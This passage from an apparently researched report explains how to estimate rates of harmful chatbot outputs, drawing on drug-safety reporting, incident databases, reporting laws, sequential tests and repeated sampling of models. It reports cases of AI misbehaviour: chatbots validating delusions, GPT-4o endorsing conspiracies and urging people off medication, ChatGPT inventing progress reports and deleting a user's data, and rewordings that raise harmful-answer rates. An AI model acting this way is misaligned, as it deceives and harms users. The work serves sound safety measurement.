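If users report only 0.1% of harmful events, the million messages could contain 3,000 of them. Those 3,000 would lead to three complaints on average, and to none about 5% of the time.

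The bound is even weaker for users in crisis. If the log has 500 crisis messages and users report 6% of harmful replies, the upper bound on the rate of harmful replies to them is 10%. If users report 0.1%, there is no bound, because even if all 500 replies were harmful, there would be a 61% chance that nobody complained.

The share of harmful replies that users report also has to be an average over all harmful replies, including those sent to people who would never complain. Suppose an operator's survey suggests that users report 12% of harmful replies, which gives a bound of 25 in a million. If half of the harmful replies go to people in crisis who neither report them nor answered the survey, the true share is 6% and the bound is 50 in a million.

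### Nobody knows the share for chatbots

No one has established what share of harmful chatbot outputs users report, so the 6% in the table comes from a different field. It mostly describes health professionals, whose job includes looking for reactions and who have an official place to report them. Chatbot users aren't trained to look for harmful outputs, and many don't know that anyone wants their reports, so it would be surprising if they reported a larger share.

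The closest thing to an estimate of the share of harmful outputs that get reported comes from comparing two numbers in the self-harm case study by Mengesha and colleagues. They estimate that 4 million US conversations about self-harm went wrong in 2025, and they found six individual cases for that year in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. That is 1.5 cases per million conversations. If this were the reporting share, a million messages without a complaint would give an upper bound above 100% on the rate of harmful outputs, so it would not limit the rate at all.

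But this ratio is not a true reporting share. The 4 million are conversations, while the six cases are people who hurt themselves or came close to it, and most bad conversations presumably do not end that way. The 4 million figure is also probably too high. If the real number were a hundred times smaller, the ratio would rise to 0.015%, which would still give a bound of 20,000 in a million.

Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, are also scarce. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* reported that the FTC received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in a year, when it had about 700 million weekly users. Some concerned cancelled subscriptions or fake websites. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* later counted about 200 complaints against the major AI companies combined. At Williams and colleagues' rate of 5.6 unsafe replies about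 self-harm per 100,000, there would be 56,000 in every billion replies. But most ChatGPT users live outside the United States, and these counts leave out anyone who complained directly to the company.

An operator could measure the share of harmful outputs that go unreported with a method from drug safety. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared two rates of adverse reactions for a glaucoma treatment and a brand of artificial tears. The first was spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold, and the second was reactions per 10,000 daily doses used in an active surveillance study, where investigators followed the patients. The ratio of the two rates shows how much the spontaneous reports miss.

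For a chatbot, the graded log can serve as the surveillance study. Suppose reviewers grade a random million messages out of a billion and find 40 replies with dangerous medical advice. If reviewers catch 80% of such replies, the true number is about 50 per million, or 50,000 in the billion. If users sent 100 complaints about such advice over the same period, they reported about 0.2% of cases.

An operator can estimate the share of harmful replies that users report only for harms common enough to appear in the graded sample. For a harm with no known cases, the operator has to use the share for a milder harm, and the drug evidence gives little reason to expect the two shares to match. Users might be more likely to report a reply that shocked them than one that was merely wrong, or they might be too unwell to report it.

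### Why users may not complain

Some users want the harmful output. A person who asks for a method of self-harm and gets one is unlikely to complain. Milder cases follow the same pattern. Sharma and colleagues looked at Claude conversations on which users had left feedback, and found that those with at least moderate potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. An operator who relied on the feedback buttons would conclude that these conversations had gone well.

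Other users do not recognise the harm. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases where people adopted false beliefs that Claude had validated and then seemed to act on them, for instance by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended.

In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts of mental health harm that the Human Line Project, a support group, collected through an online form between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of these, and relatives, partners and others close to a user wrote the other 90. Loss of insight, meaning that the user could not see they were unwell, appeared in 60% of the accounts by people close to a user but only 22% of those by users. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people who lack insight are less likely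 to recognise or report what is happening, although relatives may also write mainly about the worst cases.

Four of the accounts described a death by suicide, and all four came from someone other than the user. Each report depended on that person knowing about both the chatbot and the form. A patient with a drug reaction usually sees a doctor who can report it, but a conversation with a chatbot often has no witness.

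Even people who want to complain may not know where to go. Reiter points out in his blog post *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that most people have never heard of the Human Line Project or the AI Incident Database. In a complaint that Gizmodo published, a Utah woman whose son was having a delusional breakdown said that ChatGPT was advising him to stop taking his medication. She had gone to the FTC rather than OpenAI because she could not find a phone number for OpenAI.

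Some users complain to the chatbot itself. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 instances in which people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and often regretted it at once. One told Claude, "you made me do stupid things". An operator who waits for formal reports would miss these complaints, but could find them by searching the log for expressions of regret.

The person harmed may also not be a user. In 2023, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to generate fake nude images of their classmates. A report button inside the app would have been of little use, because the girls in the images had never used the app and the students who had used it got what they wanted.

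Slow harms are the hardest to report because they don't happen at a particular moment. Sharma and colleagues describe users who consulted Claude in conversations of 40 to 300 or more exchanges, about everything from legal problems to whether to shower or eat first. Such a user might complain about a message limit, but probably not about another helpful answer. Among the accounts Morrin and colleagues analysed that gave a length of chatbot use, the median was 12 months. Users may therefore complain about dependence long after the conversations that caused it, if they complain at all.

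### What the public incident collections hold

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents from the news and volunteers. The largest is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. When Mengesha and colleagues counted, it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", events that could have led to harm. The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents.

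Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into such a collection as a funnel with six stages. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and pass the record on. The collection then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition of an incident. Losses compound across the stages, so if half of the cases reaching each stage passed it, only 1 in 64 would make it through all six.

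By May 2024, four named contributors had submitted about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database (Agarwal and Nene, 2025, *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*). The database's most common sources were American and British news outlets. The pool of contributors has since widened, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 123 named contributors, but most submit stories they happen to read. A harm that no journalist covers, or that appears only in a language the contributors do not read, is unlikely to be included.

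The collections also contain entries that are not incidents. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries in the OECD monitor that matched their self-harm question, but only three cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. The 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database included three safety tests and three articles about broad patterns. The year's total was six instances of harm if one counts only the individual cases, but about 10,000 to 110,000, depending on the method, if one also counts the people behind those articles.

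In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) drew from these collections 1,331 incidents that harmed someone under 18 or credibly could have. The incidents involved all kinds of AI, from image generators to a school's weapons detector. The OECD monitor supplied 1,143, a smaller collection called AIAAIC supplied 141, and the AI Incident Database supplied 47. Each incident had to be public and detailed enough for the researchers to classify the harm and the failure behind it.

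| Type of harm to the child | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Sexualisation | 316 |
| Sexual exploitation | 131 |
| Addiction or compulsive use | 79 |
| Self-harm | 69 |
| Desensitisation | 0 |

Jiao and colleagues warn that these numbers reflect what reaches the public, not how often each harm happens. Fake nude images of a classmate cause a scandal and often a police investigation, whereas a child who gradually comes to depend on a chatbot gives reporters nothing to write about. The problem is clearest for desensitisation, where the count is zero, because it would be absurd to conclude that AI has never made a child indifferent to violence or abuse.

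In one of their cases, a 14-year-old boy formed a close relationship with a Character.AI chatbot over several months and then died by suicide. The harm developed slowly, possibly without any single reply breaking a safety rule, and the case became public because he died. If he had become just as dependent but survived, it would probably not have been recorded.

The collections are still useful because a well-documented case proves that a harm can happen, and a count of such cases gives a minimum for the true number, though not a maximum. If an operator searches them for its chatbot's name and finds nothing, that is mainly evidence that the chatbot has not been in the news.

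Health records can reveal harm to people who never file a report. Reiter describes a study of psychiatric notes in Denmark from September 2022 to June 2025. The study found 38 cases, in fewer than 0.1% of the patients, in which chatbot use had done harm, for example by strengthening a delusion. A case could be counted only if a clinician learned about the chatbot use and recorded it, so 38 is also a minimum.

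### Who has to report incidents, and how fast

The EU and a few US states have passed laws that require companies to report incidents instead of leaving reporting to volunteers, but the duties are narrow.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities | 15 days in most cases, 10 after a death |
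| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to the EU AI Office | Without undue delay |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control | 72 hours |

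The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the two American deadlines and adds that a similar law takes effect in Illinois at the start of 2027. Mengesha and colleagues describe who must report and what they must report.

These laws leave out many companies. A shop that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model is not a frontier developer, and it has no duty under Article 55, which covers only the model's provider. If a customer complains about a dangerous reply, the shop doesn't have to tell any authority unless its chatbot counts as high-risk.

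These laws also leave out most ordinary harms. A chatbot that encourages one person's suicide would normally fall outside the California and New York laws, because one death is below the scale of catastrophe they cover. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes a death or serious harm to someone's health, but Mengesha and colleagues think it still excludes many harms that most people would call serious. Of the accounts collected by the Human Line Project, 57% described social isolation and 33% described the breakdown of a relationship. Neither harm fits easily under any of these laws.

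In addition, the EU duties apply to incidents that have led to harm, whereas the harmful event in the running example is an output. If reviewers find replies that encourage self-harm, even thousands of them, but nobody knows what the users did next, the company may have nothing to report.

Outsiders may not learn of the incidents that companies do report. The EU authorities have no mandate to combine the reports or publish them, and the two American laws do not require public disclosure. The AI Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after release, but neither the Act nor the code of practice for general-purpose models specifies how to analyse the data.

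Compulsory reporting should arguably be narrow. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended adverse event reporting for AI three months before SB 53 became law, and suggested thresholds for who has to take part. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that vague or sweeping duties could discourage companies from cooperating and give regulators more poor reports than they can handle. They would start by requiring reports of a few precisely defined severe events and keep reporting of lesser harms voluntary.

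That would leave the reporting of most harmful chatbot replies voluntary, and underreporting in drug safety is worst where reporting is voluntary. Making reporting mandatory doesn't guarantee that it happens either. In the emergency ward where only 2 of 146 reactions led to a formal report, the law already required doctors to report some of them.

A reporting deadline also starts only when a company learns of an incident. Claude's false police tip was probably too minor for any of these laws, but if a 72-hour rule had applied, the 72 hours would have started only when Anthropic found the tip in its logs, ten weeks after Claude sent it. If a company had waited for a complaint instead, the 72 hours might never have started.

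## Finding signals in the reports that do arrive

Even if users report only a small share of harmful outputs, those reports can point to a problem. Drug regulators cannot calculate a rate of harm from reports of side effects alone, so they compare the mix of reports about one drug with the mix about all others. If liver failure makes up 5% of the reports about one drug and 1% of the reports about the rest, regulators have a reason to investigate.

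### Comparing the mix of reports

Suppose a company has received 6,400 complaints about its chatbot, 400 of them about version A. The company sorts the complaints by whether they are about the chatbot encouraging self-harm.

| | Self-harm | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| All other versions | 60 | 5,940 | 6,000 |
| Total | 80 | 6,320 | 6,400 |

Statisticians call this kind of comparison disproportionality analysis. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual measures. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the harm's share of reports about one version by its share of reports about the others. Self-harm makes up 5% of the reports about version A and 1% of those about other versions, so the PRR is 5.0. The reporting odds ratio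 (ROR) uses odds instead of shares, which gives (20/380)/(60/5,940), or 5.2. The two measures are close when the harm makes up a small share of the reports.

The information component (IC) compares the number of reports observed with the number we would expect if the version made no difference. Self-harm accounts for 80 of all 6,400 reports, or 1.25%, so we would expect 5 such reports among version A's 400, and there are 20. The IC is the base-2 logarithm of observed over expected. A value of 0 means that the count is as expected, and each additional point means a doubling. Analysts often add 0.5 to both numbers first, as in *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine* (2026):

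IC = log₂[(20 + 0.5)/(5 + 0.5)] = 1.9

Without the added 0.5, the IC would be 2.0. This adjustment is a form of shrinkage, which pulls the estimate towards zero. It barely changes the IC for version A but changes it a great deal when counts are small. Suppose a little-used version has 8 reports, one of them about a harm that appears in 8 of the 6,400 reports. The expected number is 0.01, so a single report is 100 times as many as expected, and the IC without shrinkage would be 6.6. Shrinkage reduces it to 1.6, with a 95% interval that extends well below zero. Norén and colleagues recommend shrinkage because ratios with low expected counts are sensitive to chance and can produce spurious associations.

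Regulators flag a combination when the lower end of the 95% interval is above what chance would give.

| Measure | Version A | 95% interval | Value if the version makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | 5.0 | 3.0 to 8.2 | 1 |
| ROR | 5.2 | 3.1 to 8.7 | 1 |
| IC | 1.9 | 1.1 to 2.4 | 0 |

A rule documented by EMA requires at least three reports and a PRR with a lower limit above 1. The World Health Organization has used the IC to screen its database, as Norén described in 2005. Either measure would flag Version A.

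Most flags point to problems that are already known. In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) tested the PRR on the 15 new drugs with the highest levels of reporting in Britain. They required at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far the counts depart from chance) of at least 4, which produced 481 flags for 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were known reactions and 13% probably came from the patients' underlying disease. The other 17%, or about 82, needed further evaluation.

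Cutroneo and colleagues therefore distinguish a "signal of disproportionate reporting", which is only a calculated result, from a signal, which somebody has judged worth investigating. Before making that judgment, reviewers check whether the reaction is new and read the reports. For version A, they would read the 20 complaints and the conversations, remove duplicates and check how many of the replies meet the definition of the harmful event. If version A runs in an app for people in distress, they would also have to consider whether its users simply give it more opportunities to fail.

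### What the ratios cannot show

The PRR does not account for how many messages each version answered, so a PRR of 5.0 does not mean that version A is five times as dangerous. Suppose version A answered 1 billion messages and the other versions answered 600 million in total. Version A would then have received 0.02 self-harm reports per million messages, one-fifth of the others' rate of 0.1, and its PRR would still be 5.0. An operator who has the message counts should calculate these rates too, but even they don't measure how often the chatbot gives harmful replies, because most of those replies go unreported.

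Some evidence suggests that disproportionality tracks real risk. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (2024) describes a comparison of 15 drug reactions in which larger disproportionality ratios went with larger relative risks in observational studies. But the researchers chose reactions that were already well established, which made a match more likely. Cutroneo and colleagues consider the correlation weak and warn against using these ratios to estimate incidence or rank drugs by safety.

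The ratio can also change when the chatbot's behaviour does not.

| Situation | Version A: self-harm reports | Other versions: self-harm reports | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 20 of 400 | 60 of 6,000 | 5.0 |
| Without 16 reports prompted by a news story | 4 of 384 | 60 of 6,000 | 1.0 |
| With 1,600 more complaints about lost chats in version A | 20 of 2,000 | 60 of 6,000 | 1.0 |
| With 240 more self-harm reports about version B | 20 of 400 | 300 of 6,240 | 1.0 |

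In the second row, publicity caused the entire excess. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (2025) lists news coverage, social media, legal cases and regulatory action among the influences on reporting. A lawsuit over one version of a chatbot could easily prompt 16 people to report that version and nobody to report the others.

The last two rows show masking, in which a large number of other reports hides a signal. These reports can be about something else, such as lost chats, or about the same harm in another product. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* (2026) notes that serious masking is uncommon in large drug databases and mainly affects events that people rarely report. A chatbot company's complaints may be more prone to masking, since one unpopular update can dominate them for weeks. Analysts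 can check for masking by removing the reports they suspect of causing it and recalculating.

An empty cell in the table is even harder to interpret. Suppose version C has 40 reports and none concern self-harm. If its share of such reports were the usual 1%, there would be a 67% chance of seeing none. Even at version A's 5%, the chance would be 13%. With thousands of reports, an empty cell would be strong evidence that version C's users seldom complain about harmful outputs involving self-harm, but they might seldom complain even if such outputs were common. And if the complaint form has no category for a new kind of harm, the table has no cell for it.

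### How 15 reports led to a vaccine's withdrawal

The United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, on August 31, 1998. By July 7, 1999, the country's Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) had received 15 reports of intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel folds into another. CDC, the US public health agency, gave this count in *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999) and estimated that infants had received about 1.5 million doses by then.

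Fifteen reports did not prove that the vaccine was responsible, because some infants develop intussusception without it. Early data suggested a background rate of 45 cases per 100,000 infant-years. At that rate, about 13 infants would have fallen ill by coincidence within a week of one of the 1.5 million doses. But VAERS receives reports of only a fraction of cases, so the true number of illnesses could have been much higher than 15.

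CDC did not yet know whether the vaccine caused intussusception when it recommended on July 16 that doctors suspend its use, according to *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. It also set out to collect better data. The pause did relatively little harm because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country.

Unlike VAERS, the better data included a comparison with unvaccinated infants. In early figures, the rate of intussusception was 125 per 100,000 infant-years among vaccinated infants and 314 in the week after a dose. At the second rate, about 90 infants nationwide would have fallen ill within a week of a dose, six times the number of reports in VAERS. Investigators also ran a case-control study, which compares vaccination rates between infants with the condition and similar infants without the condition. On October 22, 14 weeks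 after the suspension, CDC's advisory committee voted to stop recommending RotaShield because of its association with intussusception. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that month, according to *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*.

The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines, RotaTeq and Rotarix, each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants. About half received the vaccine, enough for a 95% chance of including at least one case of a reaction that affects 1 in 10,000 infants. The other half received a placebo and showed how often intussusception occurred without the vaccine.

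A chatbot company could follow up a signal much faster. If complaints point to version A, reviewers could grade equal random samples of replies to users in crisis, from version A and from other versions, without knowing which version wrote each reply. They could have a result within days, and the comparison would not depend on who chose to complain.

### Watching reports as they arrive

Regulators check new reports repeatedly to notice problems as early as possible. Repeatedly checking a PRR raises the chance of a false alarm, unlike the daily check of a clean log. Sequential tests use a stricter threshold to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level.

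A well-known example from vaccine surveillance is the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which Kulldorff and colleagues published in 2011. It compares the number of cases so far with the number expected from historical rates. Suppose analysts expected 5 cases and have seen 12. They find the rate that fits the data best, in this case 2.4 times the historical one, and calculate how much better it explains the count:

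5 − 12 + 12 × ln(12/5) = 3.5

This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so the data are about 33 times as likely under the higher rate (e^3.5). The test raises an alarm if the logarithm crosses a threshold, which analysts set in advance so that a harmless vaccine would have, say, a 5% chance of ever crossing it during the planned surveillance. Older sequential tests required analysts to specify the size of the increase in risk beforehand. MaxSPRT instead uses whichever increase fits the data best, but it still needs a reliable historical rate, which does not exist for a new chatbot harm.

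In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) propose a sequential test that needs no historical rate of harm. They designed it to find groups that account for too many of the reports about a system that affects many people, such as a loan-approval algorithm. They mostly define groups by age, sex or race, but note that a group could also be everyone who received a particular batch of a medicine. For a chatbot, it could be everyone who used version A.

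The method rests on three main assumptions.

- Whoever runs the test knows each group's share of all the people who use the system.
- Reports arrive independently, and the mix of people reporting does not change. Dai and colleagues explain that this can be relaxed.
- No group files more than *b* times the average number of reports per harmful event.

If a group's share of the reports is at least β times its share of users, its true risk is then at least β/*b* times the average. For example, if β is 1.75 and no group over-reports by more than 25% (*b* = 1.25), the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average. The test can establish β, but *b* must come from outside knowledge of how people report. The second assumption is also doubtful for a chatbot when a viral post prompts thousands of similar complaints in a day.

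One form of the test uses an imaginary bet, like the one for logs that contain harmful events. Suppose version A has 5% of the chatbot's users but 20 of the 80 self-harm reports. To test whether version A has more than twice its fair share of reports, a gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets that version A's share is above 10%. Each report about version A multiplies the money by 1.9, and each report about another version multiplies it by 0.9. If version A's true share were exactly 10%, the average multiplier would be 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so the gambler would not gain money on average.

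After 20 reports about version A and 60 about the others, the gambler has 1.9²⁰ × 0.9⁶⁰, or about 675 dollars. To limit the chance of any false alarm to 5%, the threshold is 20 dollars multiplied by the number of versions being watched, so 675 dollars is enough to raise an alarm with up to 33 versions. If version A's users file at most 1.5 times the average number of reports per harmful reply, their risk is at least 2/1.5, or about 1.33, times the average. This example keeps the stake fixed, whereas Dai and colleagues adjust it as reports arrive.

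### Results on vaccine reports and mortgage denials

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Researchers already knew that young men were at the highest risk, so the team checked how soon the tests would have found this. The team divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, took vaccination rates from the CDC, and allowed a 10% chance of ever flagging a group wrongly. The data gave vaccination by age and by sex but not by both together, so they estimated each group's share by multiplying the share for its age by the share for its sex.

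They ran the betting test and two versions of the simpler sequential z-test, which counts each group's reports and compares the total with a rising threshold. The faster version relies on an approximation that holds only for large numbers of reports. The table gives the number of reports each test needed in 2021 to show that a group had more than twice its share.

| Test | Men aged 18 to 29 | Boys aged 12 to 17 |
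|---|---|---|
| Approximate z-test | 34 (February 22) | 256 (May 10) |
| Betting test | 61 (March 23) | 241 (May 8) |
| Exact z-test | 69 (March 28) | 530 (May 30) |

All three tests identified young men first. They flagged the younger group later, partly because US regulators did not authorise vaccination for ages 12 to 15 until May. Dai and colleagues also shuffled the reports into 100 random orders. Within 100 reports, the approximate z-test had flagged a group in all 100 orders, the betting test in about 80 and the exact z-test in about 20. Correcting for 29 groups caused only a modest delay.

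The speed is impressive, but the tests covered only myocarditis, and nobody would have known to choose it until doctors noticed unusual cases. An operator can likewise set up a test for self-harm today, but not for a harm that nobody has thought of.

The second, harder dataset covered about 183,000 people whose mortgage applications three large US lenders had denied in 2019. Dai and colleagues wanted to find groups in which the lenders had turned down unusually many applicants with healthy finances. They defined 115 groups by race, sex and age. No reports existed, so they simulated them under three patterns of behaviour. The table shows how many reports the betting test needed on average to flag its first group.

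| Who reports most | More than 1.2 times its share | More than 1.8 times its share |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 16,425 |
| Everyone equally | 519 | 9,977 |
| Applicants with weak finances | 403 | 4,629 |

Raising the required excess from 1.2 to 1.8 made the test 11 to 26 times slower. In the first row, one of the 100 simulations had still not flagged anyone after 40,000 reports. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low threshold and raising it later, which does not invalidate the test.

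The tests flagged groups soonest when the reports were least reliable. When applicants with weak finances did most of the complaining, the betting test still flagged groups with a true risk of at least 1.65 times the average. But in one setting, the approximate z-test flagged groups whose true risk averaged only 1.05 times the overall rate. These groups were over-represented in the reports, as the test found, but they had hardly suffered more unfair denials than anyone else. Controlling the false-alarm rate does not prevent this, because the statistical guarantee applies to a group's share of the reports rather than its rate of harm.

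Neither dataset contains chatbot reports. The results show that the method can work quickly on real reports of a medical injury, but chatbot users may vary far more in how readily they complain.

### Collecting complaints about chatbots

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue that AI products need a permanent system for collecting individual reports. Anyone affected by a particular product could report an experience, an administrator would combine the reports over time, and certain patterns would trigger action. The public AI incident collections instead gather news stories about many different systems. Dai and colleagues know of no public system of the kind they propose in mainstream use for AI.

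Dai and colleagues compare two existing US systems to show why combining reports matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no new enforcement or legislation that resulted. Staff at the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) look for side effects that appear unusually often across all reports, and have found several that way.

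Social media sometimes does the same job by accident. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop their medication. Likes and reposts showed that many people had the same problem, and OpenAI reversed the update by April 29. Around the same time, people on Reddit described severe delusions that had developed over weeks of conversation. National magazines covered those stories, but OpenAI took no comparable action in response. Dai and colleagues suggest that this second problem was harder to fix and that individual stories made the pattern easier to overlook.

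They acknowledge serious objections. People might flood the system with false reports, as they sometimes do with bad reviews of films or restaurants, or too few people might take part. A company that runs its own system can ignore or conceal what it finds, while an outside group may run out of money. They reply that only a real trial can show how serious these problems are. That is a fair argument for a trial, especially if the operator also grades a sample of conversations to estimate how many harmful outputs go unreported.

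### Warnings in posts and conversations

Some evidence already exists where users discuss chatbots without filing a report. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, applied sequential tests to 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum between December 2022 and November 2025. Their software learned a set of topics from the posts and raised an alert when a topic became significantly more common than before.

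Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy began to increase after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Among several possible test set-ups, the earliest alert would have come on October 29, 2024, about six months before GPT-4o's behaviour became a public controversy. However, the researchers chose the topic knowing what had happened later. When topics were learned only from the first 16 weeks of posts, no test raised an alert, because those topics described therapy posts too poorly. Monitoring can therefore miss a real change even when people are writing about it openly.

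An alert about therapy also wouldn't show that the chatbot was causing harm, since about 20% of the posts about therapy alone described ChatGPT's positive impact. Somebody would still have to read the posts and check conversations to learn whether the new use was dangerous.

The same data include a surge in posts of the kind that can mask a signal. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the forum received about 700 posts a day, compared with an average of 125 over the three years. More than a quarter complained about a product version, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. At least 30% of those complaints also involved therapy or emotional attachment, although a separate study of ChatGPT use found that only about 2% of messages did. An analyst who filed them all under "product complaints" would have missed this pattern.

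OpenAI's *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used AI models to find conversations in which the user's mood worsened. The models then assessed whether ChatGPT had done something to cause the change, quoted the evidence, and grouped similar problems. The method didn't require user complaints or a list of expected failures.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. In one, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours. In another, it wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows without checking what the user meant, and the user lost all their data. That mistake would have been hard to recognise before the user described the result.

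Some discoveries depended on luck. One user asked ChatGPT to polish a message requesting a gift card from someone, and the judge identified the message as a possible romance scam. The search found this conversation only because the message described its sender as distressed, and the judge treated that as a sign of the user's own mood.

The number of problems found also depends on the quality of the judge. In a test set with more problem cases than ordinary traffic has, GPT-5 detected misbehaviour better than OpenAI's earlier models o3 and o1, and its severity ratings were closer to those of human experts. An operator who switches to a better judge may therefore find more problems even if the chatbot has not changed.

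Doubling the chance of finding a violation makes a search more efficient, but the search may still miss most violations. If one conversation in ten shows a worsening mood, and those conversations are twice as likely as the others to contain a violation, they account for only about 18% of the conversations with violations. Searching by mood is also likely to miss harms that users enjoy, such as flattery or the confirmation of a delusion. To find those, reviewers need to read a random sample of conversations in which the user seemed happy.

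## Estimating rates too low for a log to show

Logs and complaints can reveal a harmful output only after the chatbot has produced it. A developer can also give the model the same prompt thousands of times and count the harmful answers, a method with no equivalent in drug regulation. This can find harmful outputs that have not yet occurred in deployment.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a single answer to it produces the harmful event. The expected rate in a log is the average of its messages' elicitation probabilities. Suppose 1,000 of the million messages in the running example have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000, and the rest have a probability of zero. The log would contain one harmful event on average, with a 37% chance of containing none. But if the model answered each of those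 1,000 messages another 10,000 times, each message would produce about 10 harmful events.

Repetition lowers the bound only for the prompts the developer already has. If the model answers each of the 500 crisis messages 1,000 times without a harmful event, the upper bound on the average risk of those 500 messages falls from 0.6% to 6 in a million. The bound for crisis messages in general stays at about 0.6%. Even if 1 in 200 crisis messages always led to a harmful reply, a sample of 500 would have an 8% chance of including none of them.

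### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 openly harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public safety test. They added no tricks for getting round the models' safeguards. Each model answered every request once by choosing the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) at every step, then 10,000 times with ordinary randomness. Another model judged the answers.

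| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Testing each request only a few times can also rank models wrongly. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until each request had been tried about 1,000 times, and to more requests after that.

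The last column is very sensitive to false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if none did. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge's false alarm rate is lower than that. If false alarms were equally likely for every request, a rate of 2 in 100,000 would account for all of Olmo's flagged requests. The same rate would explain only about 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, though false alarms could explain more if the judge makes more mistakes on Llama's answers.

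These models are small and the requests are openly harmful, so the percentages do not apply to a leading chatbot in ordinary use. But they do show that one harmless answer is weak evidence that a prompt is safe.

Repeated sampling requires many more tries as harmful answers become rarer. An estimate based on x harmful answers typically has an error of about 1/√x of its value, so an error of 10% requires about 100 harmful answers. If a prompt has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, collecting that many takes about a million tries. For a probability of 1 in a billion, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of tries at about 100 billion.

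### How rewording changes the risk

An elicitation probability applies to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more dangerous, and estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each version. The table shows two of the requests, one about belittling people because of their gender and one about spreading xenophobic attitudes.

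| Request | Model | Original wording | Riskiest of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belittling | Phi-4 | 1 in 200 billion | 0.15% |
| Belittling | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7 million | 0.14% |
| Belittling | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |
| Xenophobia | Phi-4 | 1 in 1.1 million | 19% |
| Xenophobia | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7.7 million | 28% |
| Xenophobia | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

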